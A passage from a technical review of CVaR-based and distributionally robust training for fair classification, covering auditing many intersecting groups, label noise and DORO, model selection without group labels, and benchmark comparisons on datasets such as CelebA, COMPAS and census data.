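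On both data sets, the gap between the two groups' average losses narrowed as the share fell, while the average of the two losses rose. They also compared the method, on a single split, with an ordinary support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) and a method that constrains the gap directly. For suitable shares, CVaR gave trade-offs they call relatively favourable. One split is weak evidence, and a user would have to find a suitable share without seeing the test results.

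When two groups have equal weight, group-level CVaR equals the worse group's loss for every share of 50% or less. Five of the nine settings therefore have the same objective, and any difference among their results can only come from the tuning or the numerical optimisation.

A more serious limitation, which Williamson and Menon acknowledge, is that they measured the gap in the surrogate loss that the method trains on. An earlier version of *Fairness risk measures* includes results for other measures. With the zero-one loss, smaller shares generally reduced both accuracy and the gap between the groups' error rates. The same happened with AUC, a measure of ranking quality. The equal opportunity gap, which on Adult is the difference between men and women in the fraction of high earners whom the classifier identifies, also narrowed, while the balanced error (the average of the error rates in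 the two classes) rose. The effect therefore extended beyond the surrogate loss, but Williamson and Menon show it only as curves and describe the extra results as a general tendency.

The appendix calls the gap in zero-one error a violation of "demographic parity", but demographic parity concerns selection rates. These results therefore measure error disparity and are not evidence about disparate impact.

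The earlier version also tests a continuous attribute, a census weight that estimates how representative each person in the Adult dataset is. Nearly everyone becomes a separate group, and the predictions' margins vary less across individuals at a share of 10% than at 90%. This shows that the computation works, but census weight is not an attribute for which people need protection from unequal treatment.

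### Other risk measures for many groups

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, extend the idea to problems with more than two classes and to overlapping attributes. Their method combines losses at three levels:

1. Measure the risk of the losses within each combination of correct class and group.
2. For each correct class, combine the groups' risks into one number.
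3. Combine the classes' numbers into the training objective.

Each step can use a different coherent measure. For combining risks, they describe a blend of the mean and CVaR, but their experiments use the mean plus upper semideviation, so the results are evidence about a measure related to CVaR, not CVaR itself. Upper semideviation is the average amount by which risks exceed their mean. In the four-group example, only one group's risk exceeds the mean of 0.15, and it does so by 0.15, so upper semideviation adds 0.15/4 = 0.0375.

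Dentcheva and Tian scored each classifier by the ratio of the lowest true positive rate of any group to the highest. A group's true positive rate is the fraction of its actual positive cases that the classifier identifies, so a ratio of 1 means equal opportunity. On the Adult dataset, averaged over 100 runs, an ordinary SVM had a ratio of 0.833 for sex and 0.743 for race, and their method raised these to 0.953 and 0.876. When they gave 20% of the training examples the wrong group label, the ratios were still 0.946 and 0.874. Their method also had a higher F1 score, a measure of accuracy, than every other method they tested. But for sex, an older method that limits the covariance between predictions and group membership was equally fair.

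They then trained classifiers on Californian data to predict who has public health insurance, and tested them on data from eight states, including California. The table gives the average ratio across states. The "reductions approach" trains a classifier under an explicit constraint on the groups' true positive rates.

| Groups | Ordinary SVM | Covariance limit | Reductions approach | Dentcheva and Tian |
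|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2) | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.967 |
| Race (5) | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.737 | 0.819 |
| Sex and race (10) | 0.565 | 0.563 | 0.530 | 0.665 |

The advantage grows with the number of groups, while the average F1 score barely falls (0.669 against 0.670 with ten groups). But the score rose in five states and fell in three, including a drop from 0.675 to 0.640 in Texas.

Two other results make the insurance figures less impressive. First, with ten groups, Dentcheva and Tian found a statistically significant difference between the groups' true positive rates in 8.0% of runs for the ordinary SVM and 6.4% for their method. About 5% would be significant by chance if all the rates were equal, so much of the distance between 0.565 and 1 probably reflects small groups in test samples of 5,000 people. Second, they varied the strength of each level and found that the level that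 combines groups made almost no difference on the insurance data. The improvement came from the level that combines classes. If that level raises every group's true positive rate, the ratio can move closer to 1 without any change in the gap. For example, rates of 40% and 50% give a ratio of 0.8, while rates of 70% and 80% give 0.875.

Results on the Adult dataset better support penalising differences between groups. Raising the strength of the group level from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.851 to 0.950 for sex and from 0.764 to 0.839 for race.

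Any group-level measure might equalise averages while making treatment within each group less consistent. Dentcheva and Tian checked for this with an inequality index that separates differences within groups from differences between them. Their method reduced the within-group part by 3% to 6% on the Adult data and by 10% to 11% on the insurance data, whereas every method based on fairness constraints slightly increased it.

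### Constraints on the tail of the scores

Suh and Uryasev (2025), in *Fair Classification with Tail-Distribution Constraints*, apply CVaR to a classifier's scores instead of its losses, because the consequences often depend on how high a score is and not only on whether it passes a threshold. For example, a higher credit score can bring a higher credit limit, and a higher risk score can bring harsher treatment.

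They use the buffered probability of exceedance, which is the inverse of CVaR. CVaR gives the average of the highest values that make up a chosen share, so the buffered probability takes that average and gives the share. In the four-group example, the buffered probability for 0.225 is 50%, because the worst half averages 0.225, although only 25% of people are in a group above that level.

Suh and Uryasev trained logistic regression models on the COMPAS data, using each defendant's age, number of prior offences and existing COMPAS score to predict reoffending. They compared white and Black defendants under five versions of the training problem. The first two aim to equalise the share of each group above a threshold, and the other three to equalise the buffered probability.

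| Version | White | Black | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the share above the threshold | 47.03% | 47.28% | 0.25 points |
| Penalty on the difference in average loss | 47.43% | 47.36% | 0.07 points |
| CVaR constraints | 47.04% | 46.91% | 0.14 points |
| CVaR constraints and a shift in the mean | 47.04% | 47.04% | 0.00 points |
| Buffered-probability constraints | 47.15% | 46.93% | 0.22 points |

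Suh and Uryasev report that all five versions reduced the disparity, with a modest loss of accuracy. The first version equalises the share of each group that the model flags, so it is one of the few methods in this literature that act on selection rates. None of the five controls how often the model is wrong about each group. The models also include a separate constant for each race, so two defendants of different races with identical records can get different scores. The method therefore requires a person's race for prediction as well as training, which would rule it out for lenders who are not allowed to use race.

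### Testing many intersecting groups

Even an auditor who has every label may have too few people in each group, because twenty yes-or-no attributes define about a million groups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, worked out how much data an audit of so many groups requires.

An auditor can measure the gap between each group's rate of some outcome, such as approval, and the average rate across groups. The audit must distinguish a classifier with no gaps from one whose largest gap is at least ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε² people with two groups and |G|/ε² with |G| equally large groups, because the classifier might treat only one group differently and a random sample contains few members of that group. To detect a gap of 10 percentage points with an average error probability of 1%, any test needs at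 least 33,500 people when the groups are defined by ten yes-or-no attributes, and 34 million when they are defined by twenty.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the largest gap with the CVaR of the gaps, which is the average gap over the worst-off groups with a combined weight of α. This makes the test more lenient. Individual-level CVaR is an upper bound on the loss of any group with a share of at least α, but here the groups may be much smaller than α, and averaging over several of them gives a lower bound on the largest gap. If the CVaR is 0.1, some group has a gap of at least 0.1, but a low CVaR does not rule out a large gap for some group. For example, if one of 1,000 equal groups has a gap of 0.5 and the rest have almost none, CVaR at 10% is only about 0.005. CVaR equals the largest gap when α is small enough for the tail to contain a single group, but it then no longer reduces the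 amount of data needed.

The test estimates the variance of the approval rates between groups rather than CVaR itself. This variance is at least α times the square of CVaR, so it is at least αε² if CVaR is at least ε. If there are no gaps, the variance is zero. The test reports a disparity when the estimate is at least αε²/2, halfway between zero and αε².

Estimating this variance takes few people per group. If an auditor draws two people from a group, the probability that both are approved is the square of the group's approval rate, and averaging over many such pairs gives the quantity needed to estimate the variance. A group contributes a pair only if the sample includes at least two of its members. Among *n* people spread over |G| equal groups there are about *n*²/(2|G|) such pairs, so pairs start to appear when *n* is about √|G|. For the same reason, a class of 23 pupils is more likely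 than not to include two with the same birthday.

If the auditor can choose how often to sample each group, the best frequency is proportional to $w_g^{2/3}$, where $w_g$ is the group's weight. This gives small groups more than their proportional share of the sample. The test then needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{2^{H/2}}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2} + \frac{2^{H/3}}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^4}, \qquad 2^{H}=\Big(\sum_g w_g^{2/3}\Big)^3$$

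people. *H* is the Rényi entropy of order 2/3, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. When all groups have equal weight, 2^*H* is |G|, so the first term grows as √|G|. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that for equal weights no test on independent samples can do better than √|G|. Their lower bound is of order (1 − α)²√|G|/(√α ε²).

A second sampling plan needs a number of people that does not depend on the number of groups. The auditor selects groups at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, then takes two people from each selected group. Everyone in the sample is therefore part of a pair, and the number of people needed is of order 1/(α²ε⁴). The plan requires that the auditor can find two members of any group on request, and that no group's weight exceeds a small constant times ε⁴, which for ε = 0.1 is a small fraction of 0.01%.

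The table applies these formulas to equal groups with α = 25% and ε = 0.1. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures show how the requirements grow but not how many samples are needed.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Largest gap | CVaR, independent sampling | CVaR, two people per selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,000 | 1.6 million | Groups too large |
| 20 | 105 million | 17 million | 160,000 |
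| 30 | 107 billion | 177 million | 160,000 |

With ten binary attributes, the formula for CVaR gives a larger value than the formula for the largest gap, because its second term, which has ε⁴ in the denominator, dominates. The often-quoted √|G| scaling applies when the number of groups grows while α and ε stay fixed. CVaR's advantage is large only when there are very many groups. Thirty binary attributes define about a billion groups, which is more than the population of most countries, so many of the groups would be empty.

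A positive result can occur even when the CVaR is well below ε, because the test only separates a CVaR of zero from a CVaR of at least ε. Suppose every group's approval rate is 3.5 percentage points above or below the average. The variance is then about 0.00125, which is the test's threshold at α = 25% and ε = 0.1, although the CVaR of the gaps is only 0.035. An auditor who gets a positive result can conclude that the groups' rates differ, but needs more data to find out by how much and which groups are affected.

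## Training on the highest losses, and the effect of mislabelled data

Without group labels, an organisation can still minimise individual-level CVaR by training on the highest individual losses. This takes only a small change to an ordinary training program. It is difficult to do well because the tail contains few examples, and some are there only because their labels are wrong.

### One training step

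Neural networks usually learn from small random samples of the training data, called batches. At each step of ordinary training, the computer works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the batch's average loss (the gradient) and adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. CVaR training uses only part of the batch:

1. Draw a batch of *n* examples and compute the loss of each.
2. Sort the losses and find the threshold that separates the highest α*n* from the rest.
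3. Average the gradients of the examples above the threshold and ignore the others.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the average loss of those examples, then draw a new batch.

With a batch of 400 and α = 0.1, each training step uses only the 40 examples with the highest losses. These examples change during training, because an example drops out once the classifier's loss on it is low enough.

Another version stores the threshold η and adjusts it together with the parameters, as Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula allows. If more than a share α of the batch has a loss above η, the next step raises η; otherwise it lowers it. The step also multiplies the gradient of each example above η by 1/α. At α = 0.01, a batch of 128 contains about one such example, and its gradient is multiplied by 100. Curi, Levy and colleagues, in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, found that such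 large gradients usually caused numerical overflow unless the steps were made much smaller, which slowed training.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that the variance of the gradient for a batch of *n* examples is at most proportional to 1/(α*n*). Cutting α from 1 to 0.01 therefore requires batches 100 times as large to keep the same limit on the variance. They also proved that, in the worst case, the number of examples any such method must process grows in proportion to 1/α.

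A small α can also favour a useless classifier. If there are two classes and a classifier gives each a probability of 50% for everyone, every cross-entropy loss is 0.69, and so is CVaR at any share. A classifier with an error rate of α or more cannot have a lower CVaR, because each mistake has a loss of at least 0.69 and there are enough mistakes to fill the worst-off share. Curi and colleagues observed this kind of failure with linear classifiers at α = 0.01. The version with a stored threshold had the lowest CVaR of the methods they compared, but its accuracy was poor because its predictions were close to uniform.

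### Why a batch understates CVaR

Over many batches, the average loss in a batch equals the population average, but this is not true of CVaR. Suppose 10% of people have a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0, so that CVaR at 10% is 1. In a batch of ten, CVaR at 10% is the highest loss, which is 0 in the 35% of batches that contain nobody with a loss of 1. The average batch CVaR is therefore 0.65. It rises to 0.88 for batches of 100 and 0.96 for batches of 1,000.

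The CVaR computed from a batch is, on average, no higher than the true CVaR, because each batch uses the η that minimises the threshold formula for its own losses. Using the population's best η for every batch would give the true CVaR on average. Levy and colleagues proved that the shortfall is at most of order 1/√(α*n*) for losses with a fixed maximum. It shrinks faster, as 1/*n*, if losses vary gradually around the threshold.

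Training on small batches therefore minimises a smoothed version of CVaR. Each example's weight depends on its chance of landing in a batch's tail, so examples with losses just below the population threshold get some weight and those just above it lose some.

In practice, this bias was fairly small in nearly every test that Levy and colleagues ran with batches larger than about ten. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks to recognise digits in 60,000 handwritten images mixed with 600 typed ones, and to sort the ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Batches of 50 to 5,000 needed 9 to 36 times less computation than using the whole data set at every step.

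They also designed an estimator that removes most of the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch and correcting for the difference between the whole batch and its halves. Its extra noise made it slower than using moderate batches. Across their robust objectives, the surrogate loss on the worst digit subgroup fell by 17.5% to 27% compared with ordinary training, but accuracy on that subgroup improved only slightly.

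### Sampling hard examples more often

Adaptive sampling reduces the waste by changing which examples enter the batch. In Curi and colleagues' method, Ada-CVaR, every training example starts with the same weight. The sampler draws examples with probabilities that depend on their weights, and the classifier trains on every drawn example as usual. The sampler then raises the weight of each drawn example by a factor that grows with its loss and is larger for examples it rarely draws.

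The density cap in the definition of CVaR limits each example's probability of being drawn to at most 1/(α*N*), where *N* is the size of the training set. Every drawn example contributes a gradient of normal size, so the gradient is no longer multiplied by 1/α.

In one image-classification comparison, Ada-CVaR reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes through the data, and ordinary training reached it after 9. The version with a stored threshold never passed 70%. On three image data sets, Ada-CVaR matched the test accuracy of ordinary training and had a lower CVaR.

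Curi and colleagues also made some classes rarer in the CIFAR-10 training data than in the test data and trained with α = 0.1. Ada-CVaR was the most accurate method at every degree of mismatch, although its advantage over ordinary training was small for a network that could fit all the training data. The groups in this test were object classes, so the results don't show what happens to demographic groups within a class.

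The theory for Ada-CVaR is weaker than its results, because the number of steps proven to be sufficient grows with the size of the data set. Researchers still use the method for comparison, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* re-implemented it in 2026. But adaptive sampling does not make wrong labels less harmful, because a mislabelled example has a high loss whenever the sampler draws it, so its weight keeps rising.

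### Mislabelled and freak examples

A classifier that has learned the right pattern has a high loss on mislabelled examples. Suppose it gives a probability of 95% to each person's true class. Its loss is 0.05 when the recorded label is correct and 3.0 when it is wrong. If 1% of labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples make up 1% of the data in ordinary training, but 10% of the tail at α = 0.1 and the whole tail at α = 0.01, so at α = 0.01 CVaR trains the classifier only on wrong labels. Correctly labelled examples that resemble almost nothing else in the data have a similar effect. An example is a portrait in which a hat hides the hair that the classifier is supposed to classify.

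If losses lie between 0 and 1, corrupting 1% of the data changes the average loss by at most 0.01, but it can change CVaR at 10% by 0.1. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* proves a bound with the same factor of 1/α (here 10) for losses with no maximum, such as cross-entropy. The paper also gives an example of two classifiers where one has a strictly lower CVaR in the population, but adding or removing a single observation can reverse their ranking in a sample. The probability of this falls only slowly as the sample grows.

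In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested how much such examples matter on the COMPAS reoffending data. They fitted a small neural network to data on 5,049 defendants using ordinary training, CVaR and χ²-DRO. Both robust methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training even though the losses they were minimising fell steadily.

Zhai and colleagues then trained a network in the ordinary way, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. Training with CVaR and χ²-DRO became stable and accurate on the remaining 4,049 examples. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, both methods got worse again, while ordinary training got only slightly worse.

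The label-flipping test is good evidence that wrong labels damage CVaR training. The removal test is harder to interpret, because a COMPAS example can have a high loss even when its data are correct. Some defendants with low-risk records do reoffend. A classifier trained the ordinary way misclassifies roughly 31% of defendants, so deleting the 20% with the highest losses removes many hard cases along with any faulty ones. Zhai and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure might delete valid examples and miss some outliers.

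### Discarding the highest losses first

The remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), adds a filter to CVaR training. The user chooses ε, an estimate of the share of bad examples. For each batch of *n* examples, the algorithm discards the ε*n* with the highest losses and applies CVaR to the rest. With a batch of 400, ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, it discards two examples and trains on the next 80 or so. It repeats the filtering for every batch, so an example discarded at one point can contribute later.

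The quantity that DORO aims to minimise is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon} = \inf_{P'}\big\{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P') \,:\, P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon \tilde P'\big\}$$

Here $P_{\text{train}}$ is the training data, P′ is the part that DORO keeps and P̃′ is the part it discards. CVaR measures the loss on the worst subgroup, and the outer minimum is taken over the possible choices of which examples are bad, so DORO discards the ones whose removal makes that loss lowest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) therefore calls the filter an "optimistic" layer and adds it to a smoother robust objective, with a proof of convergence.

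Zhai and colleagues proved that if at most a share ε of the training data is bad, the classifier that minimises this quantity comes close to the lowest possible CVaR on the clean data. If the mean squared loss is bounded, the excess is at most of order √ε. If the means of higher powers of the loss are also bounded, the exponent of ε rises from 1/2 towards 1. No other method can improve on these worst-case bounds by more than a constant factor. However, training a neural network may not find the minimising classifier.

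A further theorem covers named groups. If each makes up at least a share α of the clean data and the root-mean-square loss is at most σ, then

$$\text{worst-group loss} \;\le\; \max\Big\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\Big\}$$

The second term can make this bound uninformative. Regardless of the training method, a group that makes up a share α of the data cannot have an average loss above σ/√α. The theorem improves on that limit only if ε is below about α/9. This means ε can be as high as about 2% for a group that makes up 20% of the data, but must be below 0.1% for the smallest group in the CelebA data, which makes up 0.85%.

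### Results on three data sets

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA's hair-colour task and CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. COMPAS had four overlapping groups by race and sex. CelebA and CivilComments each had 16 groups, formed in CelebA by crossing hair colour with eight attributes, such as male, old or wavy-haired, and in CivilComments by crossing toxicity with eight identities that a comment might mention. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent.

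| Training | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |

On CelebA, CVaR alone raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered average accuracy by about as much. DORO raised worst-group accuracy further and recovered most of the lost average accuracy. On CivilComments, CVaR alone was slightly worse than ordinary training on both measures. DORO's 3.4-point lead in worst-group accuracy on that dataset is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On COMPAS, all the differences were below one point. The filter also helped χ²-DRO, but raised its worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points on CelebA and 1.6 on CivilComments.

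The comparison between CVaR and DORO is somewhat biased towards DORO. Zhai and colleagues searched for the settings with the best worst-group accuracy, and they had more combinations to choose from for DORO because CVaR is DORO with ε fixed at 0.

DORO made CVaR training steadier, but it was still less steady than ordinary training. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes through the data was 8.6 points for ordinary training, 21.5 for CVaR and 16.8 for CVaR-DORO. With this much variation, the final model's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on which pass it is taken from.

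### The share that works best in practice

In theory, α should equal the share of the smallest group to protect. In CelebA that group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, a share of about 0.0085. But the best α was 0.1 for CVaR and 0.2 for CVaR-DORO, about 12 and 23 times that share. When Zhai and colleagues fixed ε at 0.01 and varied α, the worst-group accuracy of both DORO methods was highest at α = 0.25 and fell at α = 0.3.

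Small tails have two drawbacks that could explain this. When α equals the true share, the model learns from only three or four examples in a batch of 400. Mislabelled examples would also make up a high proportion of the tail. Zhai and colleagues conjectured that about 0.5% of CelebA's labels are wrong. If those examples have the highest losses, they make up 59% of the tail when α equals the true share, but only 2.5% when α = 0.2.

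When α is below the error rate, a classifier that gives everyone a probability of 50% can be hard to beat. On COMPAS, where ordinary training had a high error rate of 31%, the best α was 0.5.

The guarantee for small groups becomes very weak as α increases. At α = 0.2, the theorem limits the average loss of blond men only to about 23 times CVaR, so the bound does not explain the experimental improvement on CelebA. The improvement also depends on α. CVaR reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% at α = 0.1 but only 49.9% at α = 0.2, which is lower than ordinary training.

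In practice, people choose α by training with several values and comparing the results on validation data. To find the value that is best for the worst group, they need to know which group each validation example belongs to.

### When trimming removes the minority

A badly served minority and a set of wrong labels can produce the same losses. Zhai and colleagues used this to prove that no method can improve on DORO's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. Suppose classifier A has a loss of 0 on 99% of the examples and 4 on the other 1%, while classifier B has a loss of 0.2 on every example. If the 1% are a real minority, A's CVaR at 10% is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, so B is the better choice. If the 1% are errors in the data, A's true loss is 0 and B's is 0.2, so A is better. No method can choose correctly in both cases, because the training data are identical. DORO with ε = 0.01 discards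 the 1% and chooses A.

This is a practical concern on CelebA, where DORO with ε = 0.005 discards about 814 of the 162,770 images in each pass. If all of them were blond men, the classifier would learn nothing from 59% of that group. At ε = 0.01, DORO could discard the whole group.

Zhai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose until ε reached 0.005 and then fell. They suggested that the best value of ε matches the true rate of wrong labels, but accuracy would also fall if higher values discarded more members of the minority. On COMPAS, the best setting discarded the highest 20% of losses, which is enough to remove a sizeable minority.

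DORO's filter can also miss mislabelled examples, because the loss on an example is low once a flexible network has memorised its wrong label. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that adding outlier protection to CVaR and related objectives could be counterproductive, because those objectives amplify extreme examples. Their set of distributions instead limits how far data points can move, rather than how much their weights can change. For linear models with suitable losses, their algorithm has an error of order √ε even if an adversary chooses the bad examples.

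Other recent work tries to use information other than the loss to distinguish wrong labels from rare cases. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) audits a finished network without labels known to be correct. On CIFAR-10 images labelled by error-prone human annotators, its method gave a wrong label a higher suspicion score than a correct one about 96% of the time. An audit of 5,000 examples took less than half a minute. To protect minorities, such an audit must also avoid flagging rare but correctly labelled examples, and good results on common types of image do not show that it does.

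Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, showed that mislabelled data can reduce worst-group accuracy even when the groups are known. When they randomly flipped 30% of the labels in the CelebA training data, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, which uses the group labels in training, fell from 89.3% to 54.8%. Their own method gives more weight to training images that resemble minority images with the same label in a small, clean validation set, regardless of their losses. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.2% with 30% of labels flipped.

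They also tested noise that affects only minority groups, where trimming by loss is especially risky. At a noise rate of 60% among CelebA's blond men, their method had a worst-group accuracy of 84.8%, while a method that corrects labels by comparing similar images fell to 63.7%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) similarly uses a small group-labelled set to guide the weights, and its worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of the other labels corrupted. Both methods resist noise by using some group labels, which CVaR was meant to make unnecessary.

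### Choosing the final model without group labels

DORO's main results depend on group labels too. Zhai and colleagues did not use them to update the classifier, but they used group-labelled validation data to choose α and ε and to pick the best of the models each training run produced. They then tested making the final choice without group labels on CelebA. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

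| Model chosen by | Ordinary training | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR-DORO, α = 0.2, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy (needs labels) | 53.9 | 49.9 | 72.2 |
| Average accuracy | 45.8 | 39.3 | 45.4 |
| Lowest CVaR | 44.8 | 38.7 | 39.8 |
| Lowest CVaR-DORO | 44.5 | 38.8 | 41.3 |

Under each of the three rules that need no labels, DORO loses its 18-point lead and ordinary training has the highest worst-group accuracy. Even these figures overstate DORO's performance, because its α and ε were chosen in the search that used group labels.

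Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR fails because lowering an upper bound on the worst-group loss need not lower the loss itself, and because accuracy on the worst-off share ranks models almost the same way as average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues pointed out that, without some knowledge of the groups, no selection rule is guaranteed to do better than average accuracy. If a rule picks a model that is less accurate on average, that choice is no improvement for at least one possible set of groups.

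Other research shows the same dependence on group labels for validation. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) emphasises that all the methods it compares need group labels in the validation data, even those that train without them, and that all perform worse when models are selected by average accuracy. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites a drop of over 20% in worst-group accuracy from selecting models this way. *ProME* (2026) infers groups during training but still uses the true group labels for validation.

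Class labels, which are always available, can substitute for group labels. *Change is Hard* chooses models by the accuracy of the worst class when the groups are unknown, and *Rank2Replace* (2026) uses the sum of two scores that give every class equal weight. These rules can detect a classifier that performs poorly on blond people in general, but they are much less sensitive to one that fails on blond men, who make up under 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training data. If accuracy for blond men fell by 30 points, accuracy for the whole class would fall by less than two points.

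Where group labels exist, the worst group's accuracy may not be the best criterion for choosing a model, because it can depend on a few validation examples. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that with many groups, choosing by average accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy on test data than choosing by worst-group accuracy. The average accuracy of the three worst groups was a better criterion. That average is equivalent to group-level CVaR of the zero-one loss with groups weighted equally.

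## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training and other methods

Most of the favourable results for CVaR come from researchers who were proposing a version of it. Researchers who used CVaR or χ²-DRO only as a baseline for a different method have no reason to favour either, although they may tune them less carefully than their own method. In these comparisons, χ²-DRO usually has lower worst-group accuracy than plain logistic regression on tabular data. CVaR does better than ordinary training on five of twelve data sets and worse on the other seven.

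### χ²-DRO on census, credit and reoffending data

In the newest comparison, *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) tested Hashimoto and colleagues' χ²-DRO but not CVaR. They used COMPAS, 1,000 German credit records, and US census survey data from 20 randomly chosen states, where the tasks were to predict who has a job and who earns more than $50,000. The table gives overall accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in percent, averaged over random splits of the data. Group DRO had access to the group labels, and SPECTRE is Barrainkua and colleagues' own method.

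| Data and groups | Logistic regression | χ²-DRO | Group DRO | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 66.9 / 59.5 | 51.7 / 36.6 | 67.1 / 56.6 | 67.9 / 56.0 |
| German credit, sex and marital status | 72.7 / 54.7 | 54.9 / 46.5 | 74.1 / 54.5 | 71.1 / 62.9 |
| Employment in Michigan, race | 77.5 / 61.0 | 50.0 / 38.5 | 74.0 / 49.1 | 77.8 / 64.5 |
| Employment in Oregon, race | 77.3 / 67.8 | 47.2 / 36.6 | 74.3 / 58.0 | 77.5 / 69.9 |
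| Income in Arizona, race and sex | 81.3 / 35.5 | 47.1 / 19.4 | 79.7 / 45.3 | 77.2 / 65.7 |

Barrainkua and colleagues give detailed figures for ten of the census comparisons. In all ten, χ²-DRO had an overall accuracy between 47% and 56%, close to chance, and a lower worst-group accuracy than logistic regression. They attribute this to methods that reweight the training data relying too much on outliers, a problem they say surrogate losses make worse. Tuning may also explain part of the failure, since Lahoti and colleagues got better results from χ²-DRO when they tuned it for AUC, though it still did worse than ordinary training on COMPAS.

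Group DRO, which uses group labels, beat logistic regression on worst-group accuracy in only five of the ten census comparisons, so missing labels do not fully explain why logistic regression is hard to improve on.

SPECTRE also trains against a worst-case distribution *Q*, but it limits *Q* in a different way. It computes a list of numbers Φ for each person, made of sines and cosines of random combinations of the person's features, recorded separately for each class. The average of each number under *Q* must stay close to its average in the data:

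$$\big|E_Q[\Phi]-E_{\text{data}}[\Phi]\big| \;\le\; \lambda$$

The constraint discourages putting a lot of weight on a few unusual people, because doing so would shift many of these averages. *Q* can also include kinds of people who do not appear in the data, which reweighting cannot do. SPECTRE trains directly on the zero-one loss. It avoids the collapse to the ordinary error rate because the permitted shifts depend on people's features as well as on which people the classifier gets wrong.

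Across the census tasks, SPECTRE had significantly higher worst-group accuracy than logistic regression and every method that worked without labels. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had the highest overall accuracy, usually 1 to 4 points above SPECTRE's.

On COMPAS, SPECTRE did not beat logistic regression for the worst-served racial group under any of its four tuning rules. To investigate, Barrainkua and colleagues trained their type of classifier on one racial group at a time, and it still performed poorly for most groups. If a classifier predicts a group's outcomes poorly even when trained on that group alone, giving the group more weight in a larger data set is unlikely to help.

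Some of the worst-group figures are calculated from very few people. The smallest racial group had 21 members in the Michigan and Oregon data and one in the Louisiana data. If a classifier is right about 75% of a group and the test data contain three members of that group, there is a 16% chance that it is right about at most one of them, which gives a measured accuracy of 33% or less. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several such figures, so it is often low by chance. In Louisiana, logistic regression's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 26 points across splits.

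Small groups can also make a poor classifier look fair. When Barrainkua and colleagues divided the German credit data by age as well as sex and marital status, χ²-DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 29.6%, compared with 12.5% for logistic regression, but its overall accuracy was only 54.9%.

### CVaR on twelve data sets

*Change is Hard* compares CVaR directly with ordinary training on a wide range of tasks. Its researchers trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 data sets. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one with three random seeds. In the results below, they used no group labels for training or model selection, and chose the settings with the highest worst-class accuracy on the validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

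| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | DRO over classes | Class resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 70.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 57.6 | 60.2 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 63.2 | 62.9 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 66.4 | 48.2 | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | 76.8 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
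| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 35.0 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 30.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| MIMICNotes (deaths, from clinical notes) | 80.4 | 65.6 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 | 50.2 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Living17 (animals) | 27.7 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 31.4 |
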